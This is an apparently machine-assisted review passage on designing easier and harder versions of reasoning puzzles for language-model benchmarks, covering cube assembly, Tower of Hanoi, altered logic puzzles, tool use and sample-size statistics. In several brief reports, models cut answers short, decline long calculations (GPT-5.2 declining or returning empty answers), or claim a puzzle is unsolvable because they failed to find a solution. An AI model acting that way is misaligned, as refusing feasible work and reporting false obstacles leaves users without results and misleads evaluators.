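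The mazes show a similar change. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the 100 ordinary mazes from pictures, so it must have read nearly all of them correctly. It succeeded on only four of ten larger 20 × 20 mazes, and three of those four had no path. Twice it reached the output limit before finishing. Rodríguez Salgado attributes these failures to a step-by-step search that grows too long. The comparison between pictures and text covered only the ordinary mazes, so misreading could also have contributed.

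Text no longer gives every model a consistent advantage either. *DominoBench* (2026) tests multi-step physical reasoning with matching picture and text versions. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with pictures on four of the eight reported measures and better with text on the other four, never by more than eight points. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with pictures on six of the eight. DominoBench's tasks differ from MARBLE's, so these results don't show that the same models could read the slanted cube pieces in MARBLE.

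## When does the easy version test a different skill?

A set of easier and harder versions of a task works best if they all need the same ability and the harder ones need more of it. Some simplifications let the solver succeed using a different ability, so a high score on the easy version is poor evidence about the hard one. Making a task harder can also change the skill it tests. For example, a puzzle with thousands of moves may mainly test whether a model can write a long list without a mistake.

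### Two gaps in a cube

On a CUBE-easy puzzle, four pieces are in place and two faces of the cube are open. The solver can see all four edges around each open face if the two are on opposite sides, and three if they are next to each other, because the edge between them is unknown. It can look for a piece whose notches match the visible edges, or try all 32 candidates. On the full puzzle, the solver has nothing to match the first piece against, and the second piece touches the first along a single edge.

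On the full puzzle, many wrong pieces therefore fit for a while, including about five next to the first piece by the earlier estimate. The solver has to recognize a dead end, work out which piece to take back, and keep track of what it has already tried. On CUBE-easy, only about 1 puzzle in 70 allows any of the seven wrong placements at the first gap, so a model could score almost 100% without taking back a piece that fits.

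One argument for CUBE-easy is that the full puzzle repeats the same basic step, comparing edges, many more times. A small error rate in that step could explain both of o3's scores, 72% on CUBE-easy and zero on CUBE. Suppose o3 worked like the backtracking program, with about 12 placements for CUBE-easy and 370 for CUBE. If it judged each placement correctly 97.3% of the time, it would solve 72% of the easy puzzles but would solve the full puzzle only about once in 25,000 attempts, even if it never misread a picture. Its score of zero on CUBE is therefore no evidence that it couldn't retract a piece.

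Versions between these two are more informative. The hard version of the 2026 benchmark has four pieces missing. In about 40% of its puzzles, a wrong placement fits at the best starting face, so the solver sometimes has to undo a placement. When Jiang and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B the symbolic state and increased the missing pieces from two to four, its score fell from 42.5% to 7.0%. If the model had placed each piece correctly with the same probability in both versions, the score would have fallen only to 18%. Having to undo placements may explain part of the extra drop, but each piece also has more possible positions when four are missing.

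Success on the full cube is strong evidence that a model can fill two gaps, because a solver who builds the cube piece by piece has to fill the last two. Success with two gaps is only weak evidence that a model can complete the full cube, but a model that can't reliably fill two gaps has little chance of filling six.

### Puzzles that grow by one number

In a widely debated paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tried to keep the skill constant by changing only the size of each puzzle. They used four puzzles with simple rules:

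| Puzzle | Task | Size | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space | n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | n pairs | 11 trips for three pairs |
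| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | n blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which all write long reasoning before they answer. On every puzzle, their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models' reasoning became shorter, although it was well below the length limit. On the smallest puzzles, versions of the same models without long reasoning did as well or better.

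Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the model had no choices left to make and only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Search therefore can't be the main obstacle in these two puzzles, and the models must have been failing at carrying out the steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, replies that the large puzzles tested the wrong thing. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 Claude and DeepSeek could write. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within this limit, but argues that they cut their answers short. In one replication, a model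 wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models make errors long before they reach their output limit. The solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, and the first illegal move usually comes around move 40. If a model had only cut its answer short, its moves would be correct up to the point where it stopped.

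An early mistake could still be an effect of length. If a model has the same small chance of error on every move, its success rate falls sharply as the number of moves grows:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% |

A steady error rate would therefore produce a sudden collapse, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the model has switched to a worse method. But Claude's results don't fit a steady rate. It solved nearly every puzzle with five disks. Even if "nearly every" means 95%, its accuracy per move must have been about 99.8%, which predicts success on about two-thirds of the puzzles with eight disks. It solved almost none of them, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzles.

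Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve. To free the largest of twelve disks, a solver first has to move the other eleven to the middle peg, which requires moving the top ten to the last peg. The shortest solution for twelve disks therefore begins with the entire solution for ten. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. Neither the difficulty of those moves nor the length of the answer up to that point can explain this, although chance might, since there were only 25 attempts at each size.

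Lawsen also asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, very accurately wrote short functions that print the solution for fifteen disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The same function works for any number of disks, so adding disks no longer makes the task harder. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, and that writing one is no evidence that a model can follow the steps. The two findings are compatible because the models knew the method for Tower of Hanoi but could not carry it out reliably at length. That may also be why putting the method in the prompt didn't help.

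Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of answer length directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole explanation. But the total number of moves was the same, so errors could still build up. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at only four disks. They rarely made illegal moves but often went back and forth without finishing.

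### Why more pairs can be easier

The River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original paper included such puzzles and counted the models as failing them. Lawsen pointed this out, and Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They note that most of the models already failed with three pairs, so the impossible puzzles did not cause the collapse.

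The number of pairs is still a poor measure of difficulty. The boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for more, so going from three pairs to four also changed the size of the boat. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues varied the number of pairs and the boat size separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

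With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Nobody is separated from their own agent, so every position is safe. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips without any search, so the larger puzzle tests whether a model can repeat a routine. With five pairs and three seats, the solver has to split pairs up, and most ways of doing so break a rule, so the smaller puzzle tests whether the model can plan.

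Gemini also had little trouble with the puzzle of three pairs and a two-person boat, which most of the models Apple tested failed. That failure was therefore a limit of particular models, not of language models in general.

### Later models on growing puzzles

Several studies from 2026 vary the difficulty of similar puzzles and check every step with a program. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Average scores fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels.

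The models ranked differently on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro got furthest on logical formulas and Checker Jumping, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek was also the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, although it failed early on several other puzzles. If harder levels simply required more of a single general reasoning ability, the rankings would probably not differ this much.

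Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and that a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching. This is doubtful because a fixed error rate on each move also produces a sudden drop, as the table of Tower of Hanoi success rates shows.

Their checks have weaknesses too. The rules of Checker Jumping allow a jump only over a checker of the other colour, but the published checking program accepts a jump over any checker, so it could pass an illegal solution. Only two models solved even the easiest Sudoku level. The prompt writes the grid as an unbroken string of 81 characters, which may have caused some of the failures. When Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the Bridges boards, they found that format can matter a great deal.

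Newer models handle much larger problems in some tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 kept nearly perfect accuracy on the longest proofs in one set, and that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 declined only somewhat more. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 were among the weakest models, most of which did badly even on very short proofs.

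A simpler task is to work out which items are equal from a list of equalities. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning had error rates of only about 1% even at a problem size of 144, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning reached about 22%.

The drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw before the collapse isn't universal either. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on block-stacking problems grew in proportion to the plan's complexity. Since the model succeeded on these problems, the result doesn't show what happens when problems are too hard for it.

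None of these four studies includes the GPT-6 models, so the strongest current models probably fail at larger sizes than those reported. The studies show that the size at which models fail depends heavily on the model and the puzzle, and that it has changed a lot since early 2025.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) used Apple's four puzzles to test which kinds of rule a small network can learn. It trained networks with 60 million and 124 million parameters on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The better network solved 81% of the larger Blocks World puzzles but no River Crossing puzzle of any size. To check a move in Blocks World, a solver only has to look at the top of a stack, whereas in River Crossing it has to check everyone on both banks. These networks are far too small to be evidence about current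 language models, but the results show that puzzles with the same size parameter can make very different demands.

### A larger search or an unfamiliar puzzle

A model may fail on a harder version because it has to search more or because the puzzle no longer looks like the ones in its training data. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *HardcoreLogic*. They used three kinds of change to make 5,250 altered versions of ten familiar puzzles, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and logic grids.

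- Some changes make the puzzle more complex. They enlarge the search space, for example by removing givens, or make the clues less direct. In a logic grid, "the dog's owner lives directly to the right of the footballer" might become "somewhere to the right".
- Others make the puzzle unfamiliar by changing its form, such as letters in place of Sudoku digits, or its rules, such as a ban on repeated digits along the diagonals.
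- The rest make the puzzle unsolvable, so that the correct answer is to report that no solution exists.

Some puzzles combine several changes, so Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate each change's effect on open models' accuracy. The table gives the estimated drop in percentage points. A dash means they did not make that change to the puzzle.

| Puzzle | Larger search | Less direct clues | New form | New rule |
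|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario | 74.1 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Hitori | 43.5 | – | 4.4 | – |
| Sudoku | 39.1 | – | 23.1 | 14.0 |
| Crypto | 26.6 | – | – | – |
| Kakurasu | 25.9 | 12.0 | 7.6 | – |
| Minesweeper | 25.5 | – | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| Logic grids | – | 33.6 | – | – |
| Tower of Hanoi | – | – | 22.5 | – |
| Navigation | – | 10.0 | – | 5.5 |
| Skyscraper | – | 2.0 | – | 3.7 |

Enlarging the search caused the largest drop, an average of 39 points over the six puzzles where it was tried. The other three changes caused average drops of 12 or 13 points each. Part of the larger drop may come from the output limit, because a run counted as a failure if the model had not finished reasoning after 32,768 tokens.

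In the logic grids, a puzzle can become much harder without having more candidates. Knowing that one house is somewhere to the right of another rules out fewer arrangements than knowing that it is next door, so the solver has to combine more clues before it can fill in a cell.

Minesweeper gives the clearest evidence that a change can make a puzzle easier for an exact solver but harder for a model. Normally each number is the count of mines in the neighbouring cells. In the altered version, it is the count of groups of connected mines, so three neighbouring mines, two side by side and one apart, would give a 2 instead of a 3. Liang and colleagues added more clues to keep the solution unique, and an exact solver had fewer decisions to make than on the original puzzles. The models' accuracy still fell by almost 30 points. Unfamiliarity is one possible cause, but the new rule also makes each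 clue harder to use, because it requires keeping track of which mines touch.

Changes of form have a similar problem. Replacing the digits of a Sudoku with letters only relabels the puzzle, so any method that works on one version works on the other. Irregular regions, which Liang and colleagues also count as a new form, change which cells constrain each other. The regression combines both changes, so the 23-point drop on Sudoku doesn't show how much models depend on seeing digits.

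In samples of 50 failures per model, the models also misunderstood the rules and used unsuitable methods more often on the altered puzzles than on the originals. If the altered puzzles had only required more of the same work, the mix of errors would probably have changed less.

A model can correctly report that a puzzle is unsolvable without being able to show why. When the stronger open models, such as gpt-oss-120b, reported that no solution existed, they usually gave a valid reason. MiniMax-M1 often gave the same answer because it had failed to find a solution. A model can therefore score well on unsolvable puzzles by giving up, unless someone checks its explanations.

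### When the model can run code

Tools change what a puzzle tests. A model that writes a search program no longer has to search in its reasoning, remember which options it has tried, or carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. It still has to describe the puzzle correctly and choose a method that finishes in a reasonable time, which can also be hard, as GPT-5's unsuccessful searches on long Rubik's Cube puzzles showed.

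Using code would remove most of the difference between the easy and hard versions of the cube-assembly puzzle. A short backtracking program that receives the pieces as arrays can fill two gaps or build the whole cube in a fraction of a second, so the number of missing pieces hardly matters once the model has correctly written down which edges meet.

Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test their understanding. This is a good reason to exclude tools from a test of step-by-step reasoning, but the results are weaker evidence of what a model can do in practice, where it can usually run code.

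Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured how much difference code makes to a single step. The model has to recover a hidden formula one term at a time. A term equals 1 if certain input bits are all 1, and the formula gives 1 if an odd number of its terms equal 1. The prompt supplies the terms found so far and example inputs with their outputs, which depend on those terms and the next one. If an output is 1 and two of the known terms equal 1, those two cancel out, so the new term must be 1. After working this out for each example, the model has to find which bits the new term depends on.

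The number of possible next terms and the chance of guessing correctly are the same at every step, but each known term adds work because the model has to calculate its effect on every example. Supplying a longer part of the answer therefore makes the next step harder. Without code, the accuracy of small and frontier models collapsed as the number of known terms grew, but Koplow and colleagues saw no such collapse when models used code. The models evidently understood how to find the next term but could not do all the calculations in their reasoning.

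Code does not help on every task. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, tested three models on 285 problems, with and without a Python interpreter and web search. The problems fall into three groups: working out exact facts about shapes, building an object that meets several conditions, and planning a sequence of actions. The table gives each model's percentage score without tools and then with them.

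| Group | Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about shapes | 75 | 49.3 → 56.0 | 81.3 → 74.7 | 74.7 → 70.7 |
| Building | 171 | 30.2 → 34.5 | 51.4 → 63.7 | 51.9 → 66.9 |
| Planning | 39 | 27.5 → 19.7 | 39.0 → 62.6 | 50.0 → 41.7 |
| All | 285 | 34.9 → 38.1 | 57.6 → 66.4 | 57.6 → 64.4 |

The largest gain that all three models shared was on Delaunay triangulation, which joins points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. Tools raised the models' scores from between 4% and 16% to between 40% and 64%, because a standard library contains a function that computes the whole triangulation. The version with tools mainly tests whether the model can recall that function and report its output correctly.

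Without tools, GPT-5.2 declined the task or returned an empty answer in 68% of the failed attempts that Vira and Harris analysed, so these failures were not errors of geometry. With tools, this share fell to 44%. As with the long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves, a score can be low partly because a model declines to attempt a long calculation without tools.

Some scores fell when models used tools, but several of these drops were only a few problems. GPT-5.2's four-point loss on facts about shapes was three problems out of 75. Gemini's entire loss in that group came from one ten-problem task, where it solved all ten without tools and only five with them. Vira and Harris suggest that using tools can interfere with reasoning that already works. Each model attempted each problem only once, so chance could also explain many of the smaller changes.

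On Hyper-Snake, a planning game, tools raised Gemini's score from 36.3% to 95.6% but lowered Claude's by 13 points and GPT-5.2's by 11.5. The same tools can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. On another planning task, which involves leveling terrain with a series of explosions, all three models scored zero with or without tools. The outcome depends on a physical simulation that the models could not run, so writing code was not enough.

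## How can the versions be made comparable?

An easy and a hard version are simplest to compare when they come from the same solved puzzle and differ in only one way. The comparison also needs enough puzzles to tell a real drop in scores from chance. Few of the benchmarks described so far meet all these conditions, although a program that generates puzzles can meet them easily.

### Starting from a solved puzzle

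A puzzle-maker can build a difficulty ladder in five steps:

1. Generate a solved puzzle and choose an order for removing its pieces or digits.
2. Remove them one at a time, saving the puzzle after each removal as a separate version.
3. For each version, count the candidates, then run an exact solver to count the correct answers and measure its effort.
4. Copy some versions, changing only the orientation freedom or only the input format.
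5. Give each model every version of the same puzzles.

These versions are nested, meaning that an easier version includes every given of a harder one. Any correct answer to the easier version therefore also solves the harder one, which may have other correct answers too.

The order of removal matters because evenly spread holes are harder to fill, as seen with the Latin squares. A separate random order for each puzzle keeps one unusual pattern of holes from affecting a whole level.

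*REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzle generators for training language models, has settings for the number of givens, with 30 to 50 empty cells for a Sudoku and one to seven missing queens for the eight-queens puzzle. Sudokus with 30 and 50 empty cells are easiest to compare if both come from the same finished grid.

### Counting the correct answers

The puzzle on the left is the four-by-four Sudoku with five givens from an earlier section, and its only solution is on the right.

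```
1 2 . .        1 2 3 4
. 4 . .        3 4 1 2
. . . 3        2 1 4 3
. . 2 .        4 3 2 1
```

The table shows the effect of removing the five givens one by one. Each empty cell can hold any of four digits, so k empty cells give 4ᵏ candidates.

| Given removed | Givens left | Candidates | Correct answers | Odds of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4,194,304 | 1 | 1 in 4.2 million |
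| 1 in the top row | 4 | 16,777,216 | 2 | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 2 in the bottom row | 3 | 67,108,864 | 6 | 1 in 11.2 million |
| 3 in the third row | 2 | 268,435,456 | 24 | 1 in 11.2 million |
| 4 in the second row | 1 | 1,073,741,824 | 72 | 1 in 14.9 million |
| 2 in the top row | 0 | 4,294,967,296 | 288 | 1 in 14.9 million |

The first removal adds a second answer because the 1s and 3s in the top two rows can now trade places. Over the whole ladder, the number of candidates grows by a factor of 1,024 and the number of correct answers by a factor of 288, so a random guess becomes only 3.6 times less likely to be right. The empty grid isn't hard for a program either, since one that fills the cells in reading order and always tries the lowest digit first never has to backtrack.

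A puzzle-maker who wants a single answer at every level can check for a second answer after removing each given. The solver finds one answer, adds a rule forbidding it, and searches again. If it finds another answer, the puzzle-maker puts that given back and removes a different one.

Some generators make a single solution optional. In *Rectangles*, a puzzle about dividing a grid into rectangles of stated sizes, the program normally ensures a single solution, but players can turn this off. According to the manual, ambiguous puzzles can be more difficult. Extra solutions help a random guesser, but a solver who relies on deduction can get stuck where more than one answer is possible.

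If a ladder includes versions with several answers, the marking program has to check each answer against the rules, as MARBLE's validator does. On the empty grid above, comparing answers with a single stored one would reject 287 of the 288 correct answers. The number of answers can also vary within a level. For example, a single queen left on an ordinary chessboard fits between 4 and 18 of the 92 solutions, depending on its square.

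Dividing the number of correct answers by the number of candidates gives the chance baseline, which the puzzle-maker can use to correct a score. Suppose a model solves a share s of the puzzles and guesses blindly on the rest, with baseline c. Its score is then p = s + (1 − s)c, so

s = (p − c) / (1 − c).

DeepSeek-R1 scored 57% on cubes with one missing piece and no flips, where the baseline is 25%, so its corrected score is 43%. With two missing pieces, the baseline is much smaller, so the correction only lowers its score from 14% to 11%. The formula is only a rough guide, since a model that can't finish a puzzle may still rule out some candidates.

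### Changing one thing at a time

One solved cube can provide 24 versions, with one to six missing pieces, with or without flips, and as arrays or pictures. To test flips alone, the puzzle-maker can use the same pieces in two versions, all right side up in one and some turned over in the other. The baseline still changes, as the earlier table of candidates showed, so the report should give it for each version.

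If 24 versions are too many to test, the puzzle-maker can start from one the model solves about half the time and change each feature separately. Starting from a version the model almost always fails would hide the effect of making it harder, as happened in MARBLE's two-by-two comparison.

Settings that look independent can affect each other. *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) adapts 40 logic puzzles from Simon Tatham's free collection for training and testing AI. Many of these puzzles have separate settings for size and difficulty. The collection's Sudoku program, *Solo*, also lets the user choose a symmetrical pattern of givens. According to its manual, this can make a puzzle easier, because keeping the pattern symmetrical may require more givens than are needed to solve it. Someone who changes the pattern should therefore check whether the number of givens has changed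 too.

### How many puzzles are enough?

If a model solves none of n puzzles, the highest true success rate compatible with this result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the model would fail all n puzzles less than 5% of the time. The same calculation gives the lowest compatible rate for a model that solves all of them.

| Puzzles | None solved: true rate at most | All solved: true rate at least |
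|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The usual formula for error bars fails when a model solves everything or nothing, because the estimated standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is then zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the formula is also unreliable at other scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which standard software can compute.

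Comparing two versions takes fewer puzzles if the model attempts both versions of each one. Some cubes are harder than others, and this variation partly cancels out when the same cubes appear at both levels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, and they work equally well for one model on two versions. To detect a drop of size d 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs about

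n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

puzzles, where v is the variance of the difference on a single puzzle.

Suppose a model solves 60% of the easier versions and 40% of the harder ones. The table gives the margin of error for this 20-point drop with 100 puzzles per level, and the number of puzzles needed to detect it.

| Design | v | Margin with 100 puzzles (points) | Puzzles needed per level |
|---|---|---|---|
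| Different puzzles at each level | 0.48 | ±13.6 | 95 |
| Same puzzles; 25% solved only when easier, 5% only when harder | 0.26 | ±10.0 | 52 |
| Same puzzles; 20% solved only when easier, none only when harder | 0.16 | ±7.8 | 32 |

Miller's example compares two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. The paper states pairing reduces the variance by a third, but its formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so pairing halves the variance. Detecting a three-point difference would then take about 727 questions instead of the published 969.

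A cube that is hard in one version is probably hard in the others, so six versions of 100 cubes are not 600 independent puzzles. An average over all the versions needs clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustered errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, and handles the similar problem this creates by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does both paired and clustered comparisons.

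Repeated attempts at the same puzzle also add less information than new puzzles. Miller shows that if the chance of solving a puzzle is spread evenly from 0 to 1, making K attempts at each puzzle instead of one multiplies the variance of the average score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Twenty attempts at each of five puzzles then give about as much information as one attempt at each of 14 puzzles. Generators like the one by Jiang and colleagues make it easy to produce new puzzles.

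### Five Sudokus at each level

In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (June 2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested four models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle from Tatham's collection. Each kind has four levels, from trivial to hard, with five puzzles per level. Comparisons between models are paired because every model received the same puzzles, but comparisons between levels are unpaired because puzzle size differs from level to level.

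GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the trivial puzzles, 69.5% of the easy ones, 58.1% of the normal ones and 5.7% of the hard ones. Each percentage is based on 105 puzzles, so the overall decline is clear. The results for one kind of puzzle are much less orderly. The table shows how many of the five Sudokus each model solved.

| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
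| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5's change from five to four is too small to show that the hard puzzles are harder for it than the normal ones. The Wilson interval for four out of five runs from 38% to 96%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the zeros at the easy level. If ten puzzles are equally hard and a model solves five, all five will be at the same level only once in 126 times. A few oddities will turn up in 84 rows of results (21 puzzles and four models), but here all four models dropped from five to zero at the same point.

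The zeros also can't mean that GPT-5 is unable to solve small Sudokus, since it solved all the normal ones, which are full 9 × 9 grids. The prompt is a more likely cause. Berdoz and colleagues list the easy size as 9 × 4, but a Sudoku grid has to be square. *Solo* takes its size as the number of blocks in each direction. Squaring these numbers gives the right grid size when the blocks are square, so 2 × 2 becomes 4 × 4 and 3 × 3 becomes 9 × 9. Squaring 3 × 2 gives 9 × 4, but that setting makes a 6 × 6 grid with rectangular blocks.

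The prompt specifies equally sized blocks but doesn't give their shape. On a 6 × 6 grid, a block could have two rows and three columns or the reverse. A model that uses the wrong shape is solving a different puzzle, and its answer will usually fail the check. Stating the shape and rerunning the same five puzzles would test this explanation.

Other results also suggest faults in the prompts or the marking. All four models failed every trivial Rectangles puzzle, although these have only two cells, but GPT-5 solved all five on a 5 × 5 grid. No model solved any Unruly puzzle, at any level. In Unruly, the solver colours cells black or white, but the prompt doesn't specify which symbols to use for the two colours.

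The change from normal to hard also differs between puzzles. Most of the puzzles get larger. Tents, for example, goes from 8 × 8 to 15 × 15. The Sudokus stay at 9 × 9 but require more advanced deductions. GPT-5 solved only six hard puzzles of any kind, and four of them were Sudokus. DeepSeek solved none of the hard Sudokus, but for a different reason. Its output averaged exactly 65,536 tokens, which is probably the output limit. If so, every attempt ended before it could give an answer.

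### Measuring the reasoning as well as the answer

When a model solves every puzzle at two levels, its scores can't show which level is harder for it, so Berdoz and colleagues also analysed the written reasoning of the three open models. They left out GPT-5 because OpenAI does not publish its full reasoning. The analysis covers 85 correct solutions to Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees so that no two tents touch and each row and column contains a stated number of tents.

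A language model split each piece of reasoning into single claims, such as "there is no tent in this cell", and linked each claim to the earlier ones it followed from. A program then checked claims against the puzzle's clues and solution. The links are less reliable than these checks. The researchers inspected 200 links by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct.

Berdoz and colleagues use this network to measure how focused the reasoning is. They imagine one unit of flow, divided equally among the claims that have no premises. At each claim, the flow splits equally among the claims that follow from it. If the network has n claims, the solution takes k claims to state, and H is the entropy of the flow (a measure of how widely it spreads), the efficiency is

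η = (log n − H) / (log n − log k).

η is 0 when flow is spread evenly over all n claims and 1 when it is spread evenly over only k of them. Two correct solutions by Qwen3 to the same puzzle had η values of 0.059 and 0.362, a difference that accuracy does not measure.

Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (r = −0.05), but it was higher when more of the claims were true (r = 0.33). Longer reasoning tended to contain more checking relative to the claims that led to the solution (r = 0.53). Berdoz and colleagues also compared ten failed attempts with 35 correct ones on grids of the same sizes. The failed attempts made about 50% more claims, their efficiency was 57% lower, and their first error came about twice as early in the chain of deductions.

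These figures come from one kind of puzzle, and ten failures are too few for precise estimates. The values also depend heavily on which claims the analysis includes. In a test on a few solutions, average efficiency was above 0.8 for each model when the analysis included the claims that state the final answer, and about 0.15 when it left them out. Efficiency scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both count claims in the same way.
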